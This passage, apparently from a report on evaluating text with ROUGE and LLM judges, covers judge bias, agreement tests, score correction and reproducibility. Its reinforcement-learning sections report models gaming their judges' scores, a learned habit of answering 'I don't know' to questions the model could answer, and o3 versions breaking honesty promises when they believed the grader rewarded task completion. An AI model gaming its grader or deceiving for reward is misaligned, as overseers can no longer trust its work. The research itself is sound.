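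A judge that gives nearly every text the same score can appear to prefer its own texts. Suppose a judge gives every text a 6, while other judges give its texts a 4. It would seem to overrate its own texts by two points, even though it scores them no higher than any others. When Chae and colleagues included the two judges that barely distinguished between sets, their estimate of self-preference rose from 0.003 to 0.181 points.

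### How ROUGE's biases compare

ROUGE gives higher scores to texts that share more words with the reference, so if a model writes the references, other texts in that model's style have an advantage. This can resemble self-preference, but anyone can find the cause by checking who wrote the references and which words match.

ROUGE's length bias is also easier to predict than an LLM judge's, because the formula fixes how much unmatched words lower F1. When a text gets longer, an LLM judge might raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the judge and whether the extra words are useful. A team has to test this on its own examples, and again whenever it changes the judge.

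ROUGE's errors can be easy to detect but hard to correct. Reporting recall as well as F1 shows whether extra length caused a low score, and using more references makes the score depend less on one writer's wording. But even with both changes, ROUGE can still give high scores to false sentences that reuse the reference's words.

Order bias in an LLM judge can't be detected from a single score, but a few extra runs can reduce it. Self-preference is harder to detect and to reduce. Detecting it takes verifiable answers, human ratings or other judges, and the remedies for a single judge remove only part of it. ROUGE can help find self-preference because it doesn't have the same bias, unless the judge's model family wrote the references. If the judge ranks its own family's outputs much higher than ROUGE does, those outputs are good candidates for a blind human check.

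## Comparisons between judges and tests of whether one can replace a human

Switching to a different LLM judge can change how strict the scores are, how the systems rank, and the verdict on an individual text, though these do not always change together.

In the study of German law exams, Nagl and colleagues had six LLMs grade the same solutions with the same rubric. The table shows each judge's average difference from the human reviewers on a 100-point scale. The last two columns cover 15 solutions from each of 12 LLMs. A solution passes at 50 points.

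| Judge | Difference, solutions by people | Difference, solutions by LLMs | Pass rate of the 12 LLMs | Rank correlation with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | −0.5 | 62% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | 58% | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 | 71% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 | 59% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 | 74% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +8.7 | +16.7 | 88% | 0.92 |

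The judges differed so much in strictness that their pass rates ranged from 58% to 88%, but they ranked the systems, which varied widely in quality, in nearly the same order. ROUGE's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini's, so replacing GPT-5.4 mini with ROUGE changed the order only slightly more than replacing it with Gemini or Qwen did.

Even with a correlation of 0.92, judges can disagree about which model is best. Four of the judges ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and the other two ranked GPT-5.4 first, while GPT-5.4 mini ranked GPT-5.4 third.

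Individual grades were much less reliable than the averages. On the solutions written by people, GPT-5.4 mini's errors cancelled out almost exactly, but its grade for a given solution was too high or too low by an average of 10.8 points, enough to turn many narrow passes into fails.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Two judges can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, such as accepting "Sydney" as the capital of Australia.

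*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (September 2026) found a clear case of shared error in two small, locally run open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people rated the same answers.

| Comparison | Pearson correlation | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and people | 0.275 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and people | 0.340 | 18.6 |
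| Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 0.531 | 16.9 |

Both judges' scores were too high, Llama's by an average of 23.0 points and Qwen's by 9.5. The judges also agreed with each other more than either did with people. If their scores had only the quality that people rated in common, the correlation between them would be about 0.09, the product of their correlations with the human ratings (0.275 and 0.340). Most of their agreement must therefore come from something else that raises or lowers both judges' scores.

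The study doesn't identify the cause. Noise in the human ratings can't be the cause, because the nine people agreed almost perfectly. Length is also unlikely, since longer answers got slightly higher scores from Llama and slightly lower ones from Qwen. Both judges may have rewarded fluent wording in wrong answers, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

Which judge was better depended on the task. For maths, Qwen's scores correlated with human scores at 0.51, compared with 0.03 for Llama. For following instructions, Llama's correlation was higher, at 0.46 compared with 0.15 for Qwen. Each figure comes from only 60 answers. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, so the results may not carry over to the output of current systems.

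### Changing the judge on a research benchmark

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests systems that search for papers and write the "related work" section of a new one. LLM judges assess qualities such as organisation, coverage of essential facts and whether the cited sources support the text. To test how much the choice of judge matters, the paper compares the scores that GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave to five systems.

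The correlations between judges were often above 0.9. GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed significantly on every measure, but Llama 4 did not always agree with them:

- On coverage of essential facts, its correlation with each of the other two judges was not statistically significant.
- On the relevance of the sources, its correlation with GPT-4o was not significant.
- On whether citations supported the text, its correlation with DeepSeek was not significant.

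Patel and colleagues consider these discrepancies minor because even the lowest correlation was above 0.41, but five systems are too few to support that conclusion. At that sample size, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.41 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.95, so the judges might rank a larger set of systems very similarly or in nearly opposite orders.

High agreement between judges also did not show how well they agreed with experts. In a separate check, PhD students labelled references as important or unimportant to a paper, and the benchmark's LLM judge gave the same label 65.9% of the time. Since the students called about half of the references important, Cohen's kappa is only about 0.32.

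### The alternative annotator test

Human raters disagree with each other too, so a judge can be useful without matching them perfectly. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose checking whether the judge agrees with a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. The test has four steps:

1. Leave out one rater and use the other raters' scores as the standard.
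2. For each text, check whether the judge or the left-out rater is closer to that standard. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Compare their success rates. The judge beats the rater if its rate is significantly higher than the rater's rate minus an allowance.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The judge's winning rate is the share of raters it beats. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance according to the cost of human work, at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. They recommend using at least three raters and 50 to 100 texts.

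Suppose the judge succeeds on 65 of 100 texts and the left-out expert on 60, including 25 ties that count for both. A lead this small could easily be chance (p = 0.28). With the allowance of 0.2, the results only have to show that the judge isn't more than 20 percentage points behind the expert, and they easily do (p < 0.01).

A judge can therefore pass even if it is worse than the expert. With enough texts, it could pass with a success rate of 55% against the expert's 70%. Because the test measures agreement with the group, it also can't detect a mistake that all the raters share.

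On SummEval, six LLM judges from 2024 rated summaries without seeing example ratings, and none beat any of the experts. Adding four examples to the prompt raised the average winning rate to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini and 0.59 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, on samples of 100 ratings. Calderon and colleagues say the examples brought the judges' scores closer to the human distribution, so the original failure probably came partly from how strictly the judges scored.

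The success rate can also be misleading when most texts get the same rating. On SummEval, Mistral 7B's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.12, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o, yet Mistral 7B had the higher average success rate (0.62 against 0.48). Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of ratings, which can favour a judge that scores nearly everything high.

### Six judges of law exams

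Nagl and colleagues applied the test to their six judges, with five reviewers and an allowance of 0.15. On the 30 human-written solutions, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed, each with a winning rate of 0.60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.40, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.20, and Qwen3.5 397B had a rate of 0.

The two passes are weak evidence. Each reviewer had graded only 14 to 21 of these solutions, and with five reviewers the winning rate can only change in steps of 0.20. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 mini's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Leaving out two solutions that Claude Opus had failed to score raised that rate from 0.60 to 0.80.

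No judge passed on the 15 solutions by LLMs. GPT-5.4 mini's winning rate was 0, both against the group of reviewers and when the standard was the grade from the person who wrote the exam task. This result matters more for the benchmark, because its purpose is to grade solutions by LLMs.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the judge was worse than the reviewers, since each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of these solutions. But the judge's average success rate also fell, from 0.62 to 0.41, so the small sample probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

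### A newer version of the test

The original test is hard to use when each rater scores only a few texts, as crowd workers often do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *AltRA-Test* by measuring agreement within small panels. They draw three human ratings for each text, replace one with the LLM's, and check how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. Repeating this on many random samples shows how certain the result is.

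By default, the test allows disagreement to grow by at most a tenth. Human agreement on the SummEval sample, measured by alpha, was 0.60, so disagreement was 0.40 and alpha could fall by 0.04. Including Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, while including GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, a larger drop than the test allows.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations passed with a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. The number rose to 95 with each model's best prompt, but picking the best of up to five prompts on the same data makes a pass by chance more likely. Results depended heavily on the task, with every text model passing at identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews and none at rating persuasiveness.

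Omar and colleagues checked the test itself on an image-labelling dataset with known correct answers. The test passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. About 100 items were often enough. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in simulations even random answers could pass when agreement was below 0.1.

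### Panels and rotating judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the influence of any one judge's strictness, but a panel of five costs five times as much per text. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges instead. The first answer goes to judge A, the second to judge B and so on, so that every judge scores an equal share of each system's answers. This costs the same as using a single judge if all judges charge the same price.

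The test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Five models answered the questions and scored the answers from 1 to 10. The judges differed in strictness enough to change the ranking. Qwen2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02, level with the highest average it gave any model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen's answers 5.99. The panel as a whole ranked Qwen last.

The next table compares ways of spending five judge calls per question, using the full panel's ranking as the standard.

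| Use of five calls | Kendall's tau with the panel's ranking | Runs with a different winner |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen judge scores everything | 0.661 | 51.3% |
| A random judge scores each of five answers | 0.916 | 32.8% |
| All five judges score one answer | 0.938 | 27.2% |
| The judges take turns over five answers | 0.960 | 20.0% |

Rotation is better than random assignment because no judge scores more than its share of a system's answers. It is also better than having the whole panel score one answer, because it averages over five of the system's answers as well as over the judges.

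According to the formulas from Zhu and colleagues, rotation is more precise than random assignment because it removes the variance between judges. For Qwen's answers, the estimated variance was 0.266 between answers to the same question, 0.947 between judges and 1.486 from other noise. Rotation therefore reduces the total from 2.699 to 1.752, or by 35%. Over the five models the reduction was 27% to 40%, so random assignment would need about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many calls to be equally precise.

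Rotation only reproduces the panel's average, including any mistakes the judges share. A judge's preference for its own answers also remains in that average, though with five judges it gets a fifth of the weight. The method is suitable only for comparing systems, since two individual answers may get different scores just because one went to a stricter judge.

### Correcting a judge's average with human ratings

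A small set of human ratings can correct errors that all the judges share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to do this for pass-or-fail verdicts. The method needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of acceptable texts that it passes, and its specificity, the share of unacceptable texts that it fails:

corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

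Suppose a judge passes 600 of 1,000 summaries. People rate a separate sample and find 100 summaries acceptable and 100 unacceptable. The judge passes 90 of the acceptable ones and fails 70 of the unacceptable ones, so the corrected pass rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 50%. At that rate, the judge would pass 450 of the 500 acceptable summaries and 150 of the 500 unacceptable ones, which adds up to the 600 it passed.

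With the formula from Lee and colleagues, the corrected rate has a 95% interval of 39% to 60%, whereas the uncorrected rate appears precise to within about three points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human sample, so having the judge score more summaries would help little. Even with unlimited judge scores, narrowing the interval to ten points would take about 640 human labels.

The error rates can also differ between systems. Suppose the same judge passes 60% of another system's summaries but fails only 60% of the unacceptable ones, perhaps because it is biased toward that system's style. The corrected rate is then (0.60 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1), or 40%. The first system is therefore ten points better, although the judge passed both at the same rate. Using the first system's error rates for both would have hidden this difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*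 (2026) warns against sharing error rates between systems and against small human samples, which can make the corrected results unstable.

G-Eval produces an average score instead of a pass rate, for which Lee and colleagues point to a more general method, prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method measures the judge's average error on a random sample that people also score, then subtracts that error from the judge's overall average. If G-Eval averages 4.1 over 2,000 summaries, and on a random 100 of them it averages 4.2 while people average 3.7, its average error is 0.5 and the corrected average is 4.1 − 0.5, or 3.6.

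The sample graded by humans has to resemble the texts whose scores need correcting. Gemini 3.1 Pro overrated law solutions written by people by 6.8 points and those written by LLMs by 18.2, so a correction based only on the people's solutions would leave the LLMs' grades more than 11 points too high.

Subtracting each judge's measured error narrowed the range of pass rates in the law study from 58–88% to 46–62%. Gemini went from one of the highest pass rates, 74%, to the lowest. Only 15 LLM solutions had human grades, so some of that change may be overcorrection.

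### Choosing a judge and a sample size

A judge from a different model family than the systems under test is a sensible starting point, but its scores still need to be checked against human ratings. The human-rated sample should come from the same task and include output from every system being compared. About 100 texts with three ratings each is a reasonable minimum for testing whether the judge can replace a human, though precise corrections to the judge's scores can require several times as many.

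The number of texts to score depends on the difference a team wants to detect, and an imperfect judge makes that difference look smaller. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, true pass rates of 70% and 75% appear as 72% and 75%, so a five-point gap shrinks to three points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 1,250 texts per system with perfect verdicts and about 3,400 with this judge. Giving both systems the same prompts usually reduces these numbers, because differences in prompt difficulty then affect both systems equally.

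## What happens when a model is trained on each score

Developers also use scores as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a harder test of a score than correlation with human ratings, because the model's writing keeps changing and can drift towards texts that the score overrates.

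The scrambled sentence about blood pressure, for example, gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. Summarisers rarely write scrambled sentences, so this flaw hardly affects ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings on a benchmark. But training on ROUGE-1 alone would reward a model for writing them.

Random errors in a score do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an unrelated error with the same variance, both normally distributed. Choosing texts with higher scores then still raises quality, but on average only half as much as it raises the score. If the score has a systematic error, such as extra points for padding, a model can learn to pad its texts, and quality can then fall while the score rises.

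Most of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A judge that is equally lenient with every answer therefore gives the same training signal as a strict one. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

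### ROUGE as a reward

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser to imitate human-written summaries. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward, either alone or mixed with more imitation. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
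|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then ROUGE-L and imitation | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE-1 score and wrote the worst summaries, many of which ended in fragments. One summary of a motor-racing article included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length.

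The mixture did better than imitation alone in all three columns. Imitation training penalises unlikely sequences of words, which presumably kept the sentences intact while training on ROUGE-L improved the choice of content.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, optimised ROUGE without further training by generating many summaries of a Reddit post and keeping the one with the highest score. Generating more summaries can only raise the highest ROUGE score, but people's preference for the selected summaries soon peaked. The peak was much lower than when they selected summaries with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two summaries people prefer.

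ROUGE agreed with human choices less often as the summaries improved. It matched them on about 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation, but on only about 50% of pairs from a model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. Stiennon and colleagues also found a limit to reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. When they optimised summaries heavily for the score from an early reward model, it eventually tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

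### BLEU with good references

Word overlap did much better as a reward in an experiment on following instructions. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, which measures how many of the candidate's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference. BLEU also penalises candidates shorter than the reference, and a candidate half the reference's length keeps only 37% of its score.

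They first checked BLEU against users' votes on 889 pairs of chatbot answers, with LLMs writing the references:

| Method of picking the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
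| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction reports 75.6% for the larger reward model.) A single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72%. Gemini probably did worse because its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, which left most of their words unmatched. BLEU was also weak on maths, where two correct solutions can look quite different.

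Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and trained on the 5,000 for which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote a little under half of the references in the larger set, and LLMs wrote the rest. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini judging the answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
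|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training the larger Qwen model with BLEU produced almost 90% of the improvement that training with the reward model did, compared with only about 60% for the smaller Qwen model. The results with random rewards show that extra training alone doesn't explain the larger model's improvement. Llama did slightly better with BLEU than with the reward model, and best with plain imitation.

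The human check matters because an LLM judged the benchmarks. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which reward had produced them. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of pairs, counting ties in BLEU's favour. The second rater preferred the other answer in the remaining 47.5%, so if that rater called more than 5% of pairs ties, they preferred the BLEU-trained model's answer less often than the other one. The result supports rough equality between the two rewards but can't establish it, because there were only two raters and they often disagreed (kappa of 0.34).

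Chang and colleagues say overlap worked here after failing in 2017 because starting models, references and training algorithms had improved. A modern model already writes fluent sentences, so the reward mostly serves to rank readable answers. BLEU also matches longer word sequences, so scrambled text scores badly.

The evidence on references is less clear for training than for agreement with users. Training with references by Claude or o4-mini worked as well as training with the reward model. But across the five reference models, the correlation between agreement with users and the trained model's results was only 0.34, which could easily be chance with so few models.

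BLEU was up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model's score. That speedup depends on already having good references, and when a stronger LLM writes them, the model being trained learns partly from that LLM.

### Four rewards for open-ended answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and PrefBERT, a small scorer they trained on 19,000 rated answers. PrefBERT reads the reference and the candidate and predicts a rating. The tasks included explaining a topic simply and writing longer texts.

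GPT-4 rated the final answers from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 3B.

| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
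| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed most about answers from the model trained with the reward model. This training had pushed answers towards the maximum length. GPT-4 gave them the highest average score, while the human raters gave them the lowest in the table, although both had instructions to consider conciseness. The authors may have recognised the 710-word answers, and they had an interest in PrefBERT doing well, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.44 points.

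GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings also differed on whether ROUGE-L training made the output worse. GPT-4's average fell by 0.22 points, while the human average rose by 0.10. GPT-4's rating of a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 3.21 to 2.62 after the same training, but nobody collected human ratings for that model.

PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L may be larger than the table shows. Its overall human rating of 3.36 can't be an average of its ratings on the three datasets, because all three are higher (3.50, 3.55 and 3.60).

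Poor references probably explain much of the difference from the BLEU experiment. When Li and colleagues trained the same 3B model to imitate the references directly, GPT-4's rating fell from 3.59 to 2.59, and people rated the result 1.93. In the BLEU study, imitating the references improved all three models. An overlap reward trains a model to write more like its references, so it can help only if they are better than what the model already writes. A short imitation run can check this before overlap is used as a reward.

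A smaller experiment compared ROUGE-L directly with an LLM judge as a training reward. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. Every version also earned rewards for the correct answer and the right format. Three LLMs then compared the explanations, and the resulting Elo ratings were 1507 for ROUGE-L, 1481 for the LLM judge and 1554 for a reward based on embedding similarity.

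On the usual Elo scale, ROUGE-L's lead means that the model trained on it would win about 54% of comparisons with the model trained on the judge. The difference is small and comes from one task with no human raters, so it doesn't settle which reward is better. It does show that replacing ROUGE with an LLM judge doesn't guarantee a better model.

### LLM judges as rewards

The *G-Eval* paper warned in 2023 about using LLM-based scores as rewards. If a judge favours text written by LLMs, a model trained on its scores could move further towards that style and earn higher scores without writing better. The paper called this self-reinforcement but did not test it. Later experiments mostly use separate models as judge and writer, so they test the broader concern that a model may learn to exploit any error its judge makes.

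Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to copy the ratings of a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models with the small judges' scores as the reward. Each score was a probability-weighted average, as in G-Eval, on a scale from 0 to 9.

When judges gave a score without reasoning first, most models trained on those scores eventually got close to the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while the stronger judge's ratings of the same models fell. This happened even with a 14-billion-parameter judge whose agreement with the stronger one had been 0.88 on ordinary answers. Larger judges only delayed the decline. High agreement on a fixed set of texts is therefore weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable when models are trained on its scores.

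When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the stronger judge's ratings rose too. But reading the answers showed that part of this increase didn't reflect better answers. The stronger judge had given high scores to empty answers, as LLM judges sometimes do. A second LLM judge is therefore a weak safeguard unless people also read some of the output.

The decline is easier to trace when researchers introduce the judge's error themselves. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge and tracked the judge's scores with and without that bias. In six of eight settings, the biased score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. On a medical benchmark, training without the added bias raised a model's result from 42.8 to 47.4, while three versions trained with a bias ended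 between 36.1 and 44.4.

Giving the judge the correct answer doesn't always prevent the problem. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge was given the right answers and scored maths solutions from 1 to 5. Its scores rose sharply, but the true accuracy of the model being trained peaked early. Limiting how far training could change that model reduced the damage.

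### Fine scores and shared doubts

Training on less accurate scores can still produce a better model if those scores distinguish between more answers. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical and science questions, using judges that either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. The ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two judges, they did so in seven of eight, even though that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts.

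The likely reason is that the 0–10 ratings left fewer answers with equal rewards, so GRPO had more differences to learn from. This is also an argument for G-Eval's weighted scores, which can fall between whole numbers and so break ties. Many of the differences between the trained models were small, though, and another LLM did the final scoring.

A judge's errors can also spread to questions that never appeared in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the Llama model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before.

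The model could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. The problem wasn't visible in the overall accuracy and refusal rates, and a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss because the judges had the same uncertainty.

The study also provides a counterexample to the concern about self-reinforcement. Rewarding a model for giving the majority answer among its own earlier samples worked about as well as using an answer key, and it kept about nine in ten of those capitals. This method suits short factual answers because agreement between samples is easy to check. An essay has no obvious majority answer, so the result may not extend to the texts that G-Eval usually scores.

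### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. "Grader" here means any automated process that scores a model's output, so the results aren't specific to LLM judges.

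The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
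|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed the late version's behaviour. The invented documents didn't make it willing to break promises, since it did so about as often before reading them.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend varied between tests. When Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts between users and company leaders, with no grader involved, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training.

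## Audits of whether published scores can be reproduced

Most published ROUGE scores are hard to reproduce because the papers leave out the settings. ROUGE gives the same score whenever the texts and settings are the same, while an LLM judge can give a text a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next.

### An audit of 2,834 papers

In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) searched 110,689 machine learning papers for the word "rouge". The papers came from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and from five large conferences. A program labelled the papers that seemed to calculate ROUGE scores, and a person checked the labels. That left 2,834 papers, along with 831 sets of released code.

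Only 5% of the papers listed their ROUGE settings. After reviewing both papers and code, Grusky classed 20% as reproducible. The review didn't include running the code, so some of that 20% might fail in practice. It also didn't include asking authors for missing details, which might have made some of the other papers reproducible.

When papers cited a ROUGE package, 76% of the citations were to software that calculates some scores incorrectly. This isn't the share of all papers with wrong scores, because many don't name a package, and nobody can tell whether their scores are correct.

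The errors vary a lot:

- A Microsoft package, common in research on image captions, gives recall more weight than precision. The programmer seems to have confused two settings of Lin's original program. In the blood pressure example, this would raise the sixteen-word candidate's ROUGE-L from 0.67 to 0.71 and lower the five-word candidate's from 0.77 to 0.74, so it favours longer texts.
- Google's package stems some words incorrectly. It also uses random resampling for results over a whole dataset, without fixing the random numbers, so two runs on the same texts can differ.
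- The package files2rouge had no stemming before October 2019, then optional stemming, and has stemmed by default since August 2020. A paper that gives only the package's name therefore doesn't say whether it used stemming.

Grusky tested the versions available in January 2023, and developers may have fixed some of these errors since. The published scores are less likely to change. The audit found only nine recorded retractions, for any reason, among all 110,689 papers.

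### A record score from three copied sentences

Lead-3 is a baseline that copies the first three sentences of a news article. Grusky scored it on the CNN and Daily Mail dataset with Lin's program, then again with a popular package that has a serious bug. The table compares the results with the self-reported scores of five well-known systems.

| System | ROUGE-1 F1 (0–100) | Stemming |
|---|---|---|
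| Lead-3, Lin's program | 40.34 | yes |
| T5 | 43.52 | no |
| BART | 44.16 | no |
| PEGASUS | 44.17 | yes |
| SimCLS | 46.67 | yes |
| BRIO | 47.78 | yes |
| Lead-3, faulty package | 73.89 | no |

The faulty package treats every character as a word, and any two English texts share most of their letters. The paraphrase "hypertension eased for the majority of people treated" had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.125 against the blood pressure reference, but counting letters instead of words raises it to 0.74. Counting letters also gives the unrelated sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" a score of 0.58 against the same reference.

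Anyone who knows the field would be suspicious of a score of 73.89. Smaller errors are more likely to mislead because they look like progress. Stemming raised Lead-3's ROUGE-1 score by 1.68 points, more than three times the difference of about 0.50 points that Grusky reports for top models. PEGASUS leads BART by 0.01 points in the table, but only PEGASUS used stemming. If stemming helped BART as much as it helped Lead-3, BART would lead by 1.67 points.

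The effect can be larger on other texts. In *CiteBench*, Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) tested systems that write descriptions of earlier work for scientific papers. Switching from Hugging Face's version of ROUGE to files2rouge raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points. The researchers traced this to stemming, and found further effects from how the packages split text into words and handle stop words.

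Their two strongest models differed by between 0.02 and 1.46 points of ROUGE-L on the five test sets, so the choice of package mattered more than the choice between those models. Copying scores from one paper to another can be even more misleading. On one of the test sets, an earlier paper reported 18.82 for a baseline that copies the opening sentences. Funkquist and colleagues got 13.34 for their version of this baseline and 16.53 for their best model. Someone who put the older figure in the new table would conclude that the baseline beat the best model. The two papers' set-ups also differed in other ways.

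### The references are a setting too

*References Matter* found that two teams using the same package can get different ROUGE rankings because their references differ. With one reference per SummEval article, BLEURT, the metric trained on human ratings, gave the most stable rankings.

A paper that reports ROUGE scores needs to publish its references or identify them exactly. This still matters because ROUGE appeared in 79% of the recent summarisation papers that *References Matter* surveyed.

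### Asking the same judge again

How much an LLM judge varies between identical runs depends on the model and the task. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each and measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3 32B when the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its article, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they compared chatbot conversations. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times for only 61.3% of those comparisons.

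Other judges are much more consistent. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, four judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each rated a set of chatbot conversations five times. Each judge's alpha across its own five ratings was between 0.92 and 0.98. Alpha also depends on how much the texts differ, so the two studies don't show that one group of models is better in general.

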